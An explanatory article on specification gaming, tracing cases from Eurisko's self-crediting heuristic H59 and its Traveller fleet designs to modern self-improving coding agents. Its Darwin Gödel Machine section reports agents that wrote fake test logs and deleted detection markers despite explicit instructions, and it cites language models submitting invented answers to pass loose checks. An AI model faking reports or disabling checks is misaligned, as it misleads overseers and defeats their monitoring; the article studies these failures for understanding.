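# Unintended solutions in evolved and learned systems, from Eurisko and the evolved circuits onward

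## How a search process can satisfy its score and miss its aim

Optimisation is the search for the best candidate in a large set, using a score to stand for how good each candidate is. Engineers use it to lay out circuits, tune the gaits of robots, repair software and train programs to play games. The designers choose what the score measures, and a computer tries candidates, using earlier results to guide later trials. Occasionally a candidate scores extremely well but is useless, because it raised its score in a way the designers had not considered. Researchers call this specification gaming. Known cases go back at least to the early 1980s, when a rule in Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering new concepts, took credit for discoveries that other rules had made. By April 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples (*Specification gaming*, 2020).

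### Search guided by a score

Most interesting problems have too many candidate solutions to try one by one. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that must get from the entrance of a room to its exit in at most 100 moves. Two binary digits can encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so a whole route is a string of 200 digits, and there are 2^200 possible strings, or more than 10^60. Scoring each route by how far from the exit the robot ends up makes the problem manageable, because the scores show which routes deserve further work.

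A genetic algorithm, a method John Holland first described in the 1960s, models this search on biological evolution. It keeps a population of candidates, copies the better-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. The string that encodes a candidate is called its genotype, and its score is usually called its fitness.

A toy example shows one round, or generation, of the algorithm. A building manager wants to light a corridor at night. The corridor has six ceiling lamps in a row, and a string of six digits records which are on (1) and which are off (0). A sensor under the third lamp trips when that lamp is on. The manager scores each string, giving 10 points if the sensor trips, to reward light, and 1 point for each lamp that is off, to reward saving electricity. The algorithm starts from four random strings.

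| String | Lamps on | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110110 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2 | 7% |
| 001011 | 3, 5, 6 | 13 | 43% |
| 111100 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 | 40% |
| 010011 | 2, 5, 6 | 3 | 10% |

In the next step, selection, the program draws four parents at random, and each string's chance of being drawn equals its share of the total score. The teaching text *A Simple Genetic Algorithm* pictures this as a roulette wheel with slots of unequal width. Suppose the draws give 001011 twice, 111100 once and 010011 once, so that 110110 leaves no copies.

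Crossover then swaps the tails of two parents. If the program cuts 001011 and 111100 after the third digit, the offspring are 001100 and 111011. Cutting 001011 and 010011 after the second digit gives 000011 and 011011. Finally, mutation gives every digit a small chance of flipping. Mitchell suggests a chance of about one in a thousand per digit, so in a population this small most generations would have no flips. Suppose one happens here and changes the fourth digit of 001100 from 1 to 0.

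The new population is 001000, 111011, 000011 and 011011, with scores of 15, 11, 4 and 12. The average score rose from 7.5 to 10.5 in one generation, and 15 is the highest score any of the 64 possible strings can reach. Real runs typically take 50 to 500 generations or more, and runs that start from different random numbers will differ in their details.

Reinforcement learning also raises a number by trial and error, but it usually works on a single agent that acts over time. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new situation. It gets no list of correct actions. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links situations to actions, to increase the total reward over the long run. Timing causes much of the difficulty, since an action that brings a reward now may reduce later rewards by more, and a reward may arrive long after the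 action that led to it. A simple genetic algorithm gives a candidate one score for a whole trial and then copies or discards it, whereas the learning agent keeps acting and changing. In the corridor, such an agent might switch lamps each minute as people came and went, with the manager's score for that minute as its reward.

### Aim, specification and scorer

The manager wanted people to be able to see the floor along the whole corridor, for as little electricity as possible. Suppose that each lamp lights the floor beneath itself and its immediate neighbours. Two lamps, the second and the fifth, are then enough. This arrangement, 010010, scores 4, while the top-scoring arrangement, a single lamp above the sensor, scores 15 and leaves half the corridor dark. The score conflicted with the manager's aim from the start. Of the original four arrangements, only 110110 and 010011 lit the whole floor,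 and they had the two lowest scores.

This section distinguishes between the aim, the specification and the scorer. The aim is what the designers want, whether or not they have written it down. The specification is the task as they wrote it: the score, the test conditions and the rules on what is allowed. In the corridor example, it includes the position of the sensor as well as the points. Krakovna and colleagues use the term just as broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. The scorer is whatever produces the number. In the corridor it is a sensor and a few lines of arithmetic, and elsewhere it is a simulator, a test program or a person watching a screen.

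The scorer needs its own name because the score it gives can differ from the one the written task calls for. Suppose that turning on the second and sixth lamps together causes electrical interference that trips the sensor. The string 010001 would then score 14 points with no light above the sensor, failing both the manager's written rule and her aim. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every specification has some physical form of this kind, whether it is a function stored on a computer or a set of preferences in somebody's head. An agent that can alter that physical form can raise its reward by doing so, which they call reward tampering.

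When an environment is simple enough, the aim can be written in code. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of simple grid environments for testing learning agents. Besides the reward, each has a function, hidden from the agent, that measures the behaviour the researchers intended. Comparing the two shows at once whether the agent has done the job. Few experiments include such a function. For most of the older cases, the aim has to be inferred from what the experimenters wrote, often after they knew the result.

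### What counts as specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". An earlier list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, posted in 2018, applied the term to both evolutionary algorithms and learning agents. It described the category as "somewhat vague" and reserved it for clear hacks, excluding solutions that were merely mediocre. An arrangement with every lamp off, for example, would not count as gaming, because it also scores badly.

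In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) still define specification gaming as an action that scores highly and that the developers or users did not intend. In one of their tests, a language model must complete a set of small tasks, one of which has an empty instruction file, and the model learns that the check on its answers is loose. It is gaming the specification if it submits an invented answer that passes and doesn't mention the missing instructions. They also note that "reward hacking" sometimes means only exploiting a score during reinforcement learning, and sometimes any exploitation of a score.

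*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition that compares a true reward function with a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for it. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true total. The manager's score fails this test, because moving from 101010, which lights the whole floor, to 001000 raises the score from 13 to 15 and darkens half the corridor. If every policy is available, including those that choose their actions partly at random, then two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only when one of them is constant. Since almost every proxy therefore fails the test, it gives little help in telling a harmless score from a dangerous one.

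*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a threshold instead. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving for a system that learns to drive. In symbols, J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), where J is the expected total, R the true reward and π the optimised policy. Whether a result counts as hacking therefore depends on the baseline. If the corridor used to be pitch dark, one lamp is an improvement and not a hack, but if the old arrangement was 101010, the same lamp is a hack. Both answers are reasonable, which suggests that the looser definition in words works better for old experiments where nobody recorded a baseline.

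### Bugs, good surprises and wrong goals

An ordinary bug makes a program do something its programmer did not intend, whether or not a search is running. A sensor that gave random readings would spoil the manager's run, but no string could keep scoring well because of it. The interference between lamps two and six raises the same string's score every time, so selection would copy that string and the fault would become part of the solution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who run evolution inside computers, puts exploited bugs and badly chosen scores in separate categories. Krakovna and colleagues count both as specification gaming, because they consider the bug less important than the false assumption behind it. The wider usage seems right for the corridor, because "the sensor responds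 only to light" was part of the task as the manager set it up, even if she never thought to write it down.

A surprising solution can also be a good one. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that astonished expert players and proved pivotal. AlphaGo was scored on winning, which was also the aim, so the surprise did no harm. Other cases are harder to classify. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that earned points for following a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the experimenters expected even the best of them to overshoot by one step. One run produced an organism with a perfect score. It had evolved a step counter, which let it stop exactly at the end.

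The collection treats the counter as a legitimate and elegant solution, and for that trail it is. But a fixed number of steps suits a trail of one length, so someone who wanted a general trail-follower might call it a shortcut. The collection treats Adrian Thompson's tone-detecting circuit just as favorably, even though the circuit depended on the laboratory's temperature and the quirks of a single chip. Krakovna and colleagues accept that gaming and welcome novelty lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. Whether a solution counts as gaming depends on the aim, which people can disagree about.

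A system can also go wrong when its reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the coin coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to head for the end. When the coin is placed elsewhere, the agent still runs to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization.

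In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. In training, it could succeed by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It steered skilfully around obstacles, but its reward fell far below what random movement would have earned, even though it could observe that reward. The score is a practical way to distinguish goal misgeneralization, where it drops as soon as circumstances change, from specification gaming, where it is high while the behaviour is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that both faults can occur in one system.

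### No understanding required

Words like "cheat", "trick" and "outsmart" are common in accounts of these cases. They are convenient but misleading if taken literally. The program that lit the corridor contains strings, scores and random numbers, but nothing that represents a floor or a person walking. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity".

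The arithmetic of the score leads the search to the bad answer. The arrangement the manager should have wanted, 010010, scores 4 points. Turning on lamp three raises the score to 13, then turning off lamp two raises it to 14, and turning off lamp five raises it to 15. Each step flips one lamp and raises the score, so copying and chance are enough to reach the bad answer. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the desired result, and in that case a blind search will tend to reach the loophole first.

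For the same reason, a stronger search can do worse. A weaker one might have stopped at 011011, which scores 12 points and lights the whole corridor. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, and they blame the specification rather than the algorithm.

Some systems may represent the gap between score and aim, though the older cases can be explained without assuming this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length mentioned the gap more often, for instance by noting that a high score was available without knowing the task. The researchers could not tell whether such models reason about the gap more or only put it into words more.

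### What to ask of each case

Five questions make the cases comparable.

- What did the designers want? Hindsight is a hazard here, because a result looks predictable once somebody has explained it, and an aim can become sharper in the retelling than it was on the day.
- What did they score, with what instrument and under what conditions?
- What did the search find, and by what mechanism did it earn its points? A good account goes beyond "it cheated" to the sensor, the rounding error or the missing test.
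- How did anyone notice? Some experimenters grew suspicious of a score that was too good, and others only understood when they watched the candidate at work. Lehman and colleagues advise people who evolve solutions in simulation to look at them regularly, since the number alone will not reveal the problem.
- What did they change afterwards, and did the behaviour stop? If moving the sensor puts an end to the single-lamp solution, the manager has good evidence that she understood the fault. If the next run lights one lamp above the sensor's new position, she has repaired the wrong thing.

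## Eurisko and the heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began Eurisko in 1976 as a program to discover new concepts and new rules for finding them. Like a genetic algorithm, it changed its candidates and kept the better ones, but its candidates were pieces of knowledge, including the rules that made the changes. The rules could rewrite one another and write to the records the program used to judge each rule. One rule came within a point of the maximum score by adding its own name to those records.

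### Why AM ran dry

Eurisko grew out of AM, short for Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, according to the journalist George Johnson in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). One heuristic was that finding examples of a concept is a good way to explore it, and another was that a concept with few examples might need a more general version.

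AM made new concepts by editing the code that defined old ones. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) illustrates this with the test for whether two sets are equal. The test picks an element of the first set, checks that the second set contains it, removes it from both, and repeats until nothing is left. Sets chosen at random are rarely equal, and one of AM's heuristics was to loosen any test that rarely succeeds, so AM dropped the checking step. The new test removed one element from each set at a time and succeeded if both sets ran out together, so it detected whether they were the same size. That led AM to the concept of number. Another heuristic, to look at extreme cases, led it to the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes.

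After about 200 discoveries the good ones became scarce. AM defined useless concepts, such as numbers that were both odd and even, and by Johnson's account the share of useful concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets gave poor guidance about numbers. He added some new ones by hand, and the share rose slightly. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), gave the same diagnosis, that AM could not discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. It seemed simple to fix this by making heuristics one more field to explore, so that the program could generalise, specialise and combine them as it had done with sets.

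"Time after time, the results were terrible," Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983), his main paper on the program. He eventually found the reason. AM had been editing short pieces of Lisp, the programming language he wrote it in, and mathematical ideas happen to be short in Lisp. Replacing "Set" with "List" in the definition of a set of sets, for example, gives a sensible definition of a list of lists. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, such edits stopped producing anything meaningful. Heuristics had this problem from the start because each had one block of code for its conditions and one for its actions, and many of these blocks ran to more than a page.

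Lenat cut the heuristics into smaller pieces, each of a recognised type, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Small edits then began to produce working rules again. Presumably these edits also became more likely to produce rules that worked in ways he didn't want.

### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko stored all its information about a concept in a record called a unit, which was divided into slots. The unit below, abridged from Lenat's paper, describes an energy gun, a weapon in the war game for which Eurisko designed fleets.

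| Slot | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | (DefensiveWeaponType OffensiveWeaponType PhysGameObj) | The classes to which energy guns belong |
| Worth | 100 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
| InitialWorth | 500 | The starting value of Worth |
| MyWorth | 400 | How useful this unit has been to Eurisko |
| MyInitialWorth | 500 | The starting value of MyWorth |
| MyCreator | DLenat | Who or what made the unit |
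| MyTimeOfCreation | 4-JUN-81 16:19:46 | When that happened |

The prefix "My" marks facts about the record rather than the gun. Worth and MyWorth both run from 0 to 1000. The gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 over many simulated battles, because ships could carry enough armour to make these guns harmless. Its MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 because Eurisko had spent time on analogies between energy guns and other weapons that yielded little. Lenat explains that MyWorth reflected how compact a record was, how little computing time it had wasted, how many interesting analogies had used it, and how many changes to it had proved fruitful. When he discusses heuristics, he refers only to their Worth.

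Almost everything in Eurisko was a unit, including each type of slot. The unit for the IsA slot, for example, had a Worth of 600 and listed Lenat as its creator, in April 1979. The main control loop and every heuristic were also units. Each heuristic had separate slots for a quick test of whether it might apply, a slower test of whether it did, and the actions it could take. Lenat saw no need to separate rules about rules from rules about ships or numbers. Heuristics examined and changed units, including units that were themselves heuristics.

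### Agendas and the working loop

An agenda was a ranked list of tasks on one topic, such as games or number theory, with reasons for doing each one. One task Lenat mentions is "Find some examples of prime palindromes". Eurisko worked through the agendas in three nested loops, each following the pattern of select, execute and post-mortem.

The outer loop picked a topic and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, days. The middle loop picked a task. It re-rated the task at the top of the agenda by checking whether the reasons for it still held. If the task now rated lower than the next one, the loop put it back and tried again. The inner loop picked heuristics that might help with the task, tested their conditions and ran them. Other things being equal, it favoured heuristics that were specific, fast and high in Worth. After each heuristic ran, Eurisko did a brief post-mortem, recording the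 time and memory used and any units created. After the whole task, it did a longer one, counting how many heuristics had succeeded and deciding whether to put the task back on the agenda.

Worth therefore affected what happened next, because a rule with a high score could run ahead of its competitors.

Lenat also did some of the scoring himself. About every 12 hours of running time, usually in the morning, he read through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. In roughly 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts. 200 proved interesting, but only 11 of those were valuable new heuristics, so a new heuristic with an outstanding Worth was rare enough to deserve a close look.

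### How credit reached a heuristic

To judge heuristics by their results, a program has to know which heuristic produced each result. Eurisko recorded this in each unit's MyCreator slot, which held the name of the person who had typed the unit in or, if the program had synthesised it, the name of the responsible heuristic. Johnson reports that all of these slots held Lenat's name when work on the war game started, and that more and more of them held the names of heuristics as the program ran.

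Lenat's paper has no formula for turning such records into a Worth, so the following example, including its numbers, is invented. Each heuristic starts with a Worth of 500. Whenever the program rates a conjecture, it subtracts 500 from the rating and adds a tenth of the result to the Worth of every heuristic named as a discoverer. A rating of 900 adds 40 points, and a rating of 200 takes away 30. Heuristics A and B make three conjectures each. Heuristic X makes none, but it adds its own name to any conjecture already rated 800 or more, and the program then credits X as well.

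| Conjecture | Made by | Rating | Change for its maker | Change for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 900 | +40 | +40 |
| 2 | A | 400 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 200 | −30 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 850 | +35 | +35 |
| 5 | B | 300 | −20 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 350 | −15 | 0 |

A and B finish where they started, at 500, because their failures cancel out their successes. X finishes at 575 because it added its name only to the successes. If every round goes the same way, X has 950 points after six rounds and reaches the maximum of 1000 in the seventh, without contributing to any conjecture.

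This assumes that a conjecture can have several discoverers. If it can have only one, and X's name replaces the one already there, X gains just as much, but A loses 40 points a round and B loses 35. After seven rounds, A is down to 220 and B to 255. A program that favours rules with a high Worth will then rank X above A and B, the only two rules that find anything.

### The rule known as H59

Lenat writes that H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko synthesised, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He and his colleagues were excited but "could not understand at first what it was doing that was so terrific". They monitored it as it ran and found that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high worth, "this rule put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

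In the reconstructed sequence, another heuristic produced a conjecture and Eurisko gave it a high value. That value satisfied H59's condition, so H59 added its own name to the credits. The conjecture then counted as a success for H59, which raised H59's Worth. Like X, H59 had no recorded failures, because it never added its name to a poor conjecture.

Lenat does not report which edit produced H59, but it may have been an ordinary one. Heuristics routinely created units and filled in their slots, so a rule could have lost the part that made something new and kept the part that credited the rule as the creator. This is a guess, but it would explain how such a rule could arise so early in the program's life. When Lenat prepared Eurisko for the war game in June 1981, he added heuristics H61, H62 and H63 by hand. If the numbers follow the order of creation, H59 is slightly older than those.

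In Johnson's version, Lenat noticed during one run that the Worth of a newly discovered heuristic kept rising. The heuristic was searching the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserting its own name in their MyCreator slots. In Lenat's account, the heuristic instead listed itself as one of several discoverers of conjectures.

The energy gun's unit offers some evidence on this last point. In Lenat's printed version, a slot that takes a list has parentheses around its contents, even when the list has a single entry. The name in MyCreator has no parentheses, so the slot apparently held only one creator. If H59 wrote to that slot, it would have erased the real discoverer's name, as X did in the second version of the example, and lowered the scores of useful rules while raising its own. But Lenat never says which slot H59 used, and conjectures may have had a separate list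 of discoverers. Lenat's wording is the better guide, since he was there and published it a year before Johnson's article.

The two versions are not independent, because Johnson interviewed Lenat. Neither includes a run log or a listing of H59, and other researchers at the time considered Eurisko controversial. Still, the accounts agree that a rule with no useful function raised its Worth by putting its name on other rules' work.

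Lenat wanted heuristics that led to good discoveries, but Eurisko gave points to any heuristic whose name appeared on one. For most heuristics this made no difference, because their names appeared only on discoveries they had made. H59 checked for discoveries with high Worth and wrote its own name on them, without changing how Worth was calculated. Johnson writes that the rule had, in effect, learned how to cheat, though it needed only that check and an instruction to write a name.

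### Putting code beyond the rules' reach

Deleting H59 would not have stopped other rules from doing the same thing. Eurisko also had a heuristic that recommended generalising any operator with a long record of success, and H59 appeared to have an excellent record. Lenat found this kind of behaviour "particularly difficult to prevent" because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add.

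In the invented example, the post-mortem lists the units that each rule creates, so a programmer could add a check that compares the names on a conjecture with that list. X's name isn't on the list, so the check would remove it from the credits. But if the check and the list are ordinary parts of the program, a later edit may produce a variant of X that also writes to the list or deletes the check. Either variant would soon outscore the legitimate rules, just as X did, and a further check would have the same weakness.

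Lenat eventually put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the system could not modify it. He doesn't list what he protected or say whether the behaviour ever came back. To stop H59, the protected code would have had to control what could add a name to the credits. Protecting only the calculation of Worth would not have stopped it, because the fault was not in that calculation.

The repair went against the program's design, because Lenat had stored even the control loop as a unit so that Eurisko could improve it. But by his account, every attempt the program made to modify its control code had ended in bugs, so locking the core probably ruled out few useful changes.

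### Other rules that defeated themselves

Immediately after H59, Lenat describes a "bug" that he considered even stranger. During what he calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, Eurisko synthesised a heuristic for eliminating all machine-synthesised heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. Because the rule applied to itself, it was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated. If a person had typed in the same rule, it would not have applied to itself and could have gone on deleting the others. Nothing suggests that this rule scored well, so it was an ordinary mistake and a poor example of specification gaming.

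Johnson mentions "mutant" heuristics that did little except trigger themselves again, which put the program into an infinite loop. In this case the scoring did penalize the unwanted behavior, because wasted computing time counted against a unit. Eurisko also recorded each function's normal running time and memory use, which made it possible to detect loops that were not obvious from the code.

Eurisko dealt with another faulty rule without help. A heuristic called H12 had often been useful, so the program tried to generalise it. H12's quick test joined several conditions with AND, and the edited copy, H12′, joined them with OR, so that a single condition was enough. H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12 but passed the slower test no more often, so the extra attempts were wasted. Eurisko removed H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have blocked the edit.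 One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these prohibitions were bound to be too broad, so the program applied each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The ban on replacing AND with OR survived, as did a variant of a ban on generalising the quick test.

H12′ was easy to catch because Eurisko's records accurately showed that it wasn't helping. H59's records made it look highly successful, and people had to watch the rule at work to discover that it wasn't.

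Eurisko made another error when Lenat gave it units describing Lisp itself. In Lisp, EQUAL tests whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ runs faster and tests whether they are the same object in memory. Two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ. One of Eurisko's heuristics said that if one function can often replace another and uses fewer resources, the program should make the replacement wherever possible. Eurisko therefore replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. A few of the changes were improvements, but most were bugs, because a function that can often replace another cannot always do so.

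It also favoured NCONC over APPEND. Both functions join two lists, but NCONC does so by altering the original, which can damage any other part of the program that uses it. The heuristic considered speed but not correctness, so this error comes closer to specification gaming than the self-deleting rule does. Eurisko later formed a category for functions that were fast but dangerous, which Lenat thought was useful for Lisp programmers. The same line of work also uncovered a real bug in that version of Lisp, because running an EQ test before EQUAL made EQUAL faster when it should not have.

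### A recent relative: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. In practice, such proofs are almost never available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that tests each rewrite instead of proving that it is an improvement. The system works on a coding agent made up of a language model and the ordinary program code that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent edits this code while the model stays the same.

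The system starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round it draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on another test, Polyglot, success rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

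Most of this improvement looks real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, which played no part in its selection, so it can't have reached that score by exploiting some peculiarity of SWE-bench. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, where the best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench result only from 20% to 24.5%.

The case that resembles H59 comes from a smaller experiment. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which developed the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, reports that agents sometimes claimed to have used tools that they hadn't. One wrote a fake log showing that it had run a set of tests and passed them all. The log became part of the text the model worked from, and the agent went on as if its changes had been tested. Sakana AI calls this reward hacking. The label seems too strong, since the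 benchmark used its own tests to grade the final code, and the fake log mostly misled the agent that wrote it.

The researchers then tried to have the system fix the fault. They added special markers to the records of tool use, wrote a scoring function that relied on the markers to detect invented tool calls, and asked the system to improve the score, explicitly telling it not to remove the markers. Many of the resulting agents contained reasonable solutions, but some removed the markers anyway, so the function could no longer detect the invented calls and reported success. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues identify one such agent, number 114, which got a perfect score. As with the corridor lamps, a better solution scored lower. Agent number 96 left the markers alone and got 1.67, which was less than perfect.

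In both systems the candidates could alter the evidence that the scorer relied on, which leaves a scorer vulnerable even if its own code is protected. H59 added a false entry, and agent 114 removed true ones, which worked because the function treated a missing marker as a clean result. The Darwin Gödel Machine already had something like Lenat's protected code, since no agent could modify the archive or the procedure for choosing parents, but the markers were in code that the agents could edit.

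Lenat had not told Eurisko's rules to leave the credits alone, and they could not have processed such an instruction. The Darwin Gödel Machine, however, ran on a language model that received the prohibition in plain English. Agent 114 therefore violated a written part of its task, and only the scoring function failed to register the violation. Whether the model represented the deletion as a way around the test is not clear from the published accounts. H59 also depended on other rules to make discoveries it could take credit for, while an agent can delete markers without relying on anyone else's work.

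The researchers caught the deletions quickly because the archive preserved every change to every agent's code. Eurisko kept a history too, but H59 could edit the creators' names in it. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest, which is close to what Lenat settled on about four decades earlier.

Some newer systems instead let the program change more of itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes one called Hyperagents, which can edit even its procedure for making modifications. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a score for a clade, which is an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent can thus earn credit for what its descendants achieve, much as a heuristic in Eurisko earned credit for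 its discoveries. If an agent could edit the record of descent, it could raise that score by claiming another agent's descendants as its own.

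## Eurisko's fleets in the Traveller tournaments

In June 1981, Lenat prepared Eurisko for the war game Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest in designing fleets for the science-fiction game Traveller. Its publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, ran a tournament at the Origins gaming convention each July. Lenat entered one fleet in 1981 and another in 1982, and by his account both won. The designs exploited the rules in ways that dismayed the organisers, but unlike H59, they gave Lenat what he wanted.

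### The contest

Each player spent an imaginary budget of a trillion credits on warships, following more than 100 pages of rules about costs and trade-offs. A ship had about 50 parameters, covering its armour, engines, fuel, computer and weapons, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. A forum thread begun by collins355, *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, quotes further requirements. For example, the fleet had to be able to "jump" a set distance between stars, and ships holding at least a tenth of the fleet's fuel had to be able to collect more by skimming a gas giant's atmosphere.

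Players had few decisions to make during a battle. In *HG Starships*, a 1995 exchange on a Traveller mailing list, Munn, Clark and colleagues describe an admiral's main choices as which ships to put in the front line, which to hold in reserve and what to shoot at. Lenat considered most battles tactically trivial because the designs of the two fleets settled the result. The contest therefore suited a program that could design ships but had no skill in commanding them.

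With ten values for each of 50 parameters, there are 10^50 possible ships, too many to search exhaustively even before combining them into fleets. Lenat reports that the game's designers had used linear programming, a method for finding the best mix when costs and benefits simply add up, and had concluded that about 20 huge ships were optimal. Most entrants arrived at something similar. Linear programming handles thresholds badly, such as the thickness of armour at which a weapon stops doing damage, and that may be why the designers missed what Eurisko found.

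### Ten thousand simulated battles

Lenat typed in 146 units, each a record of a single concept, to describe weapons, armour, kinds of damage and game playing in general. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each fairly fast, moderately armoured and built around one huge gun. The unit for playing a fleet battle had no examples, so one of Eurisko's general heuristics added the task of finding some to the agenda. To produce each example, Eurisko designed fleets and then simulated a battle between them.

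After a battle, the program listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. If the winner had more ships and thicker armour, for example, one rule would favour more ships and another would favour thicker armour. Eurisko checked the rules against its records of past battles, and if more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others. In the example, a large fleet with thin armour would fight a small fleet with thick armour. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The program then kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth, and tried a very different design next.

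Mutation operators created new designs by changing the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and the game's rules filtered out illegal fleets before any fighting. The mutations were random at first, but as the program learned that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour tended to win, it restricted later mutations accordingly. One of its most general lessons was to choose a nearly extreme solution in almost every design decision. The final fleet had 96 of the permitted 100 ships, and most of them had an agility of 2, just above the minimum.

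Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles, each lasting 2 to 30 minutes. Lenat left the program running overnight and edited its heuristics in the morning, as he did when it worked on mathematics. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and Eurisko and thought neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised why most of them mattered. He recognised why the rest mattered and removed faulty design rules that would have wasted a lot of computing time.

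Lenat reports no run without his editing, so the 60/40 split is a judgment rather than a measurement. But it rules out the popular account that the program worked alone. *How David Beats Goliath* (Gladwell, 2009), a magazine article based partly on Lenat's recollections, says that Lenat gave Eurisko no advice. It also describes a hundred computers running ten hours a night for about a month, or about 30,000 hours of computing, whereas Lenat's paper gives 1,300 hours.

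### The fleet of 1981

Munn and colleagues reproduce a list of the winning fleet. The roles in this table come mostly from the thread that collins355 began.

| Class | Number | Tons each | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Slow, heavily armoured missile ship |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Tanker |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carrier of a meson gun, for destroying large ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Killer of small, agile ships |
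| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Small ship that was very hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Fighter of uncertain purpose |

The 75 main ships were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap and came with their own armour. They relied on many small missile launchers, and Spinward Flow, a player on another Traveller forum, points out that the rules made missiles free and unlimited. Only the Garters and Quellers had hulls that could skim a gas giant. By the listed figures, these ships held 13% of the fleet's internal fuel, slightly above the required 10%. The listed prices add up to about 1.23 trillion credits, over the budget, so they presumably leave out a discount for building many ships to one design.

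Most opponents brought about 20 large, highly agile ships, each with a huge gun and light armour.

| Point in the battle | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 96 |
| After one exchange of fire | 15 | 81 |
| After two | 11 | 70 |
| After four | 1 | 46 |

A fifth exchange destroyed the last opposing ship. Until then, Eurisko's fleet had lost more ships than it sank in every exchange. In the first, each opposing ship sank three-quarters of a ship on average, while each of Eurisko's sank about a twentieth, so one opposing ship sank as many ships as roughly 14 of Eurisko's.

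Eurisko's advantage in numbers more than made up for this. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players, Pete attributes the result to Lanchester's law. In the law's best-known form, a force's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each unit and to the square of the number of units, because a larger force both does more damage and takes longer to destroy. Eurisko's fleet had 4.8 times as many ships, and 4.8 squared is about 23, which exceeds the opponents' 14-fold advantage per ship.

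The tournament's format also helped. It had six single-elimination rounds, and the organisers restored the winner's fleet to full strength after every battle, so losing 50 ships didn't matter as long as the fleet won. Few opponents played the battle to its end. The second resigned after some calculations, without firing a shot, and later opponents gave up in the first or second exchange.

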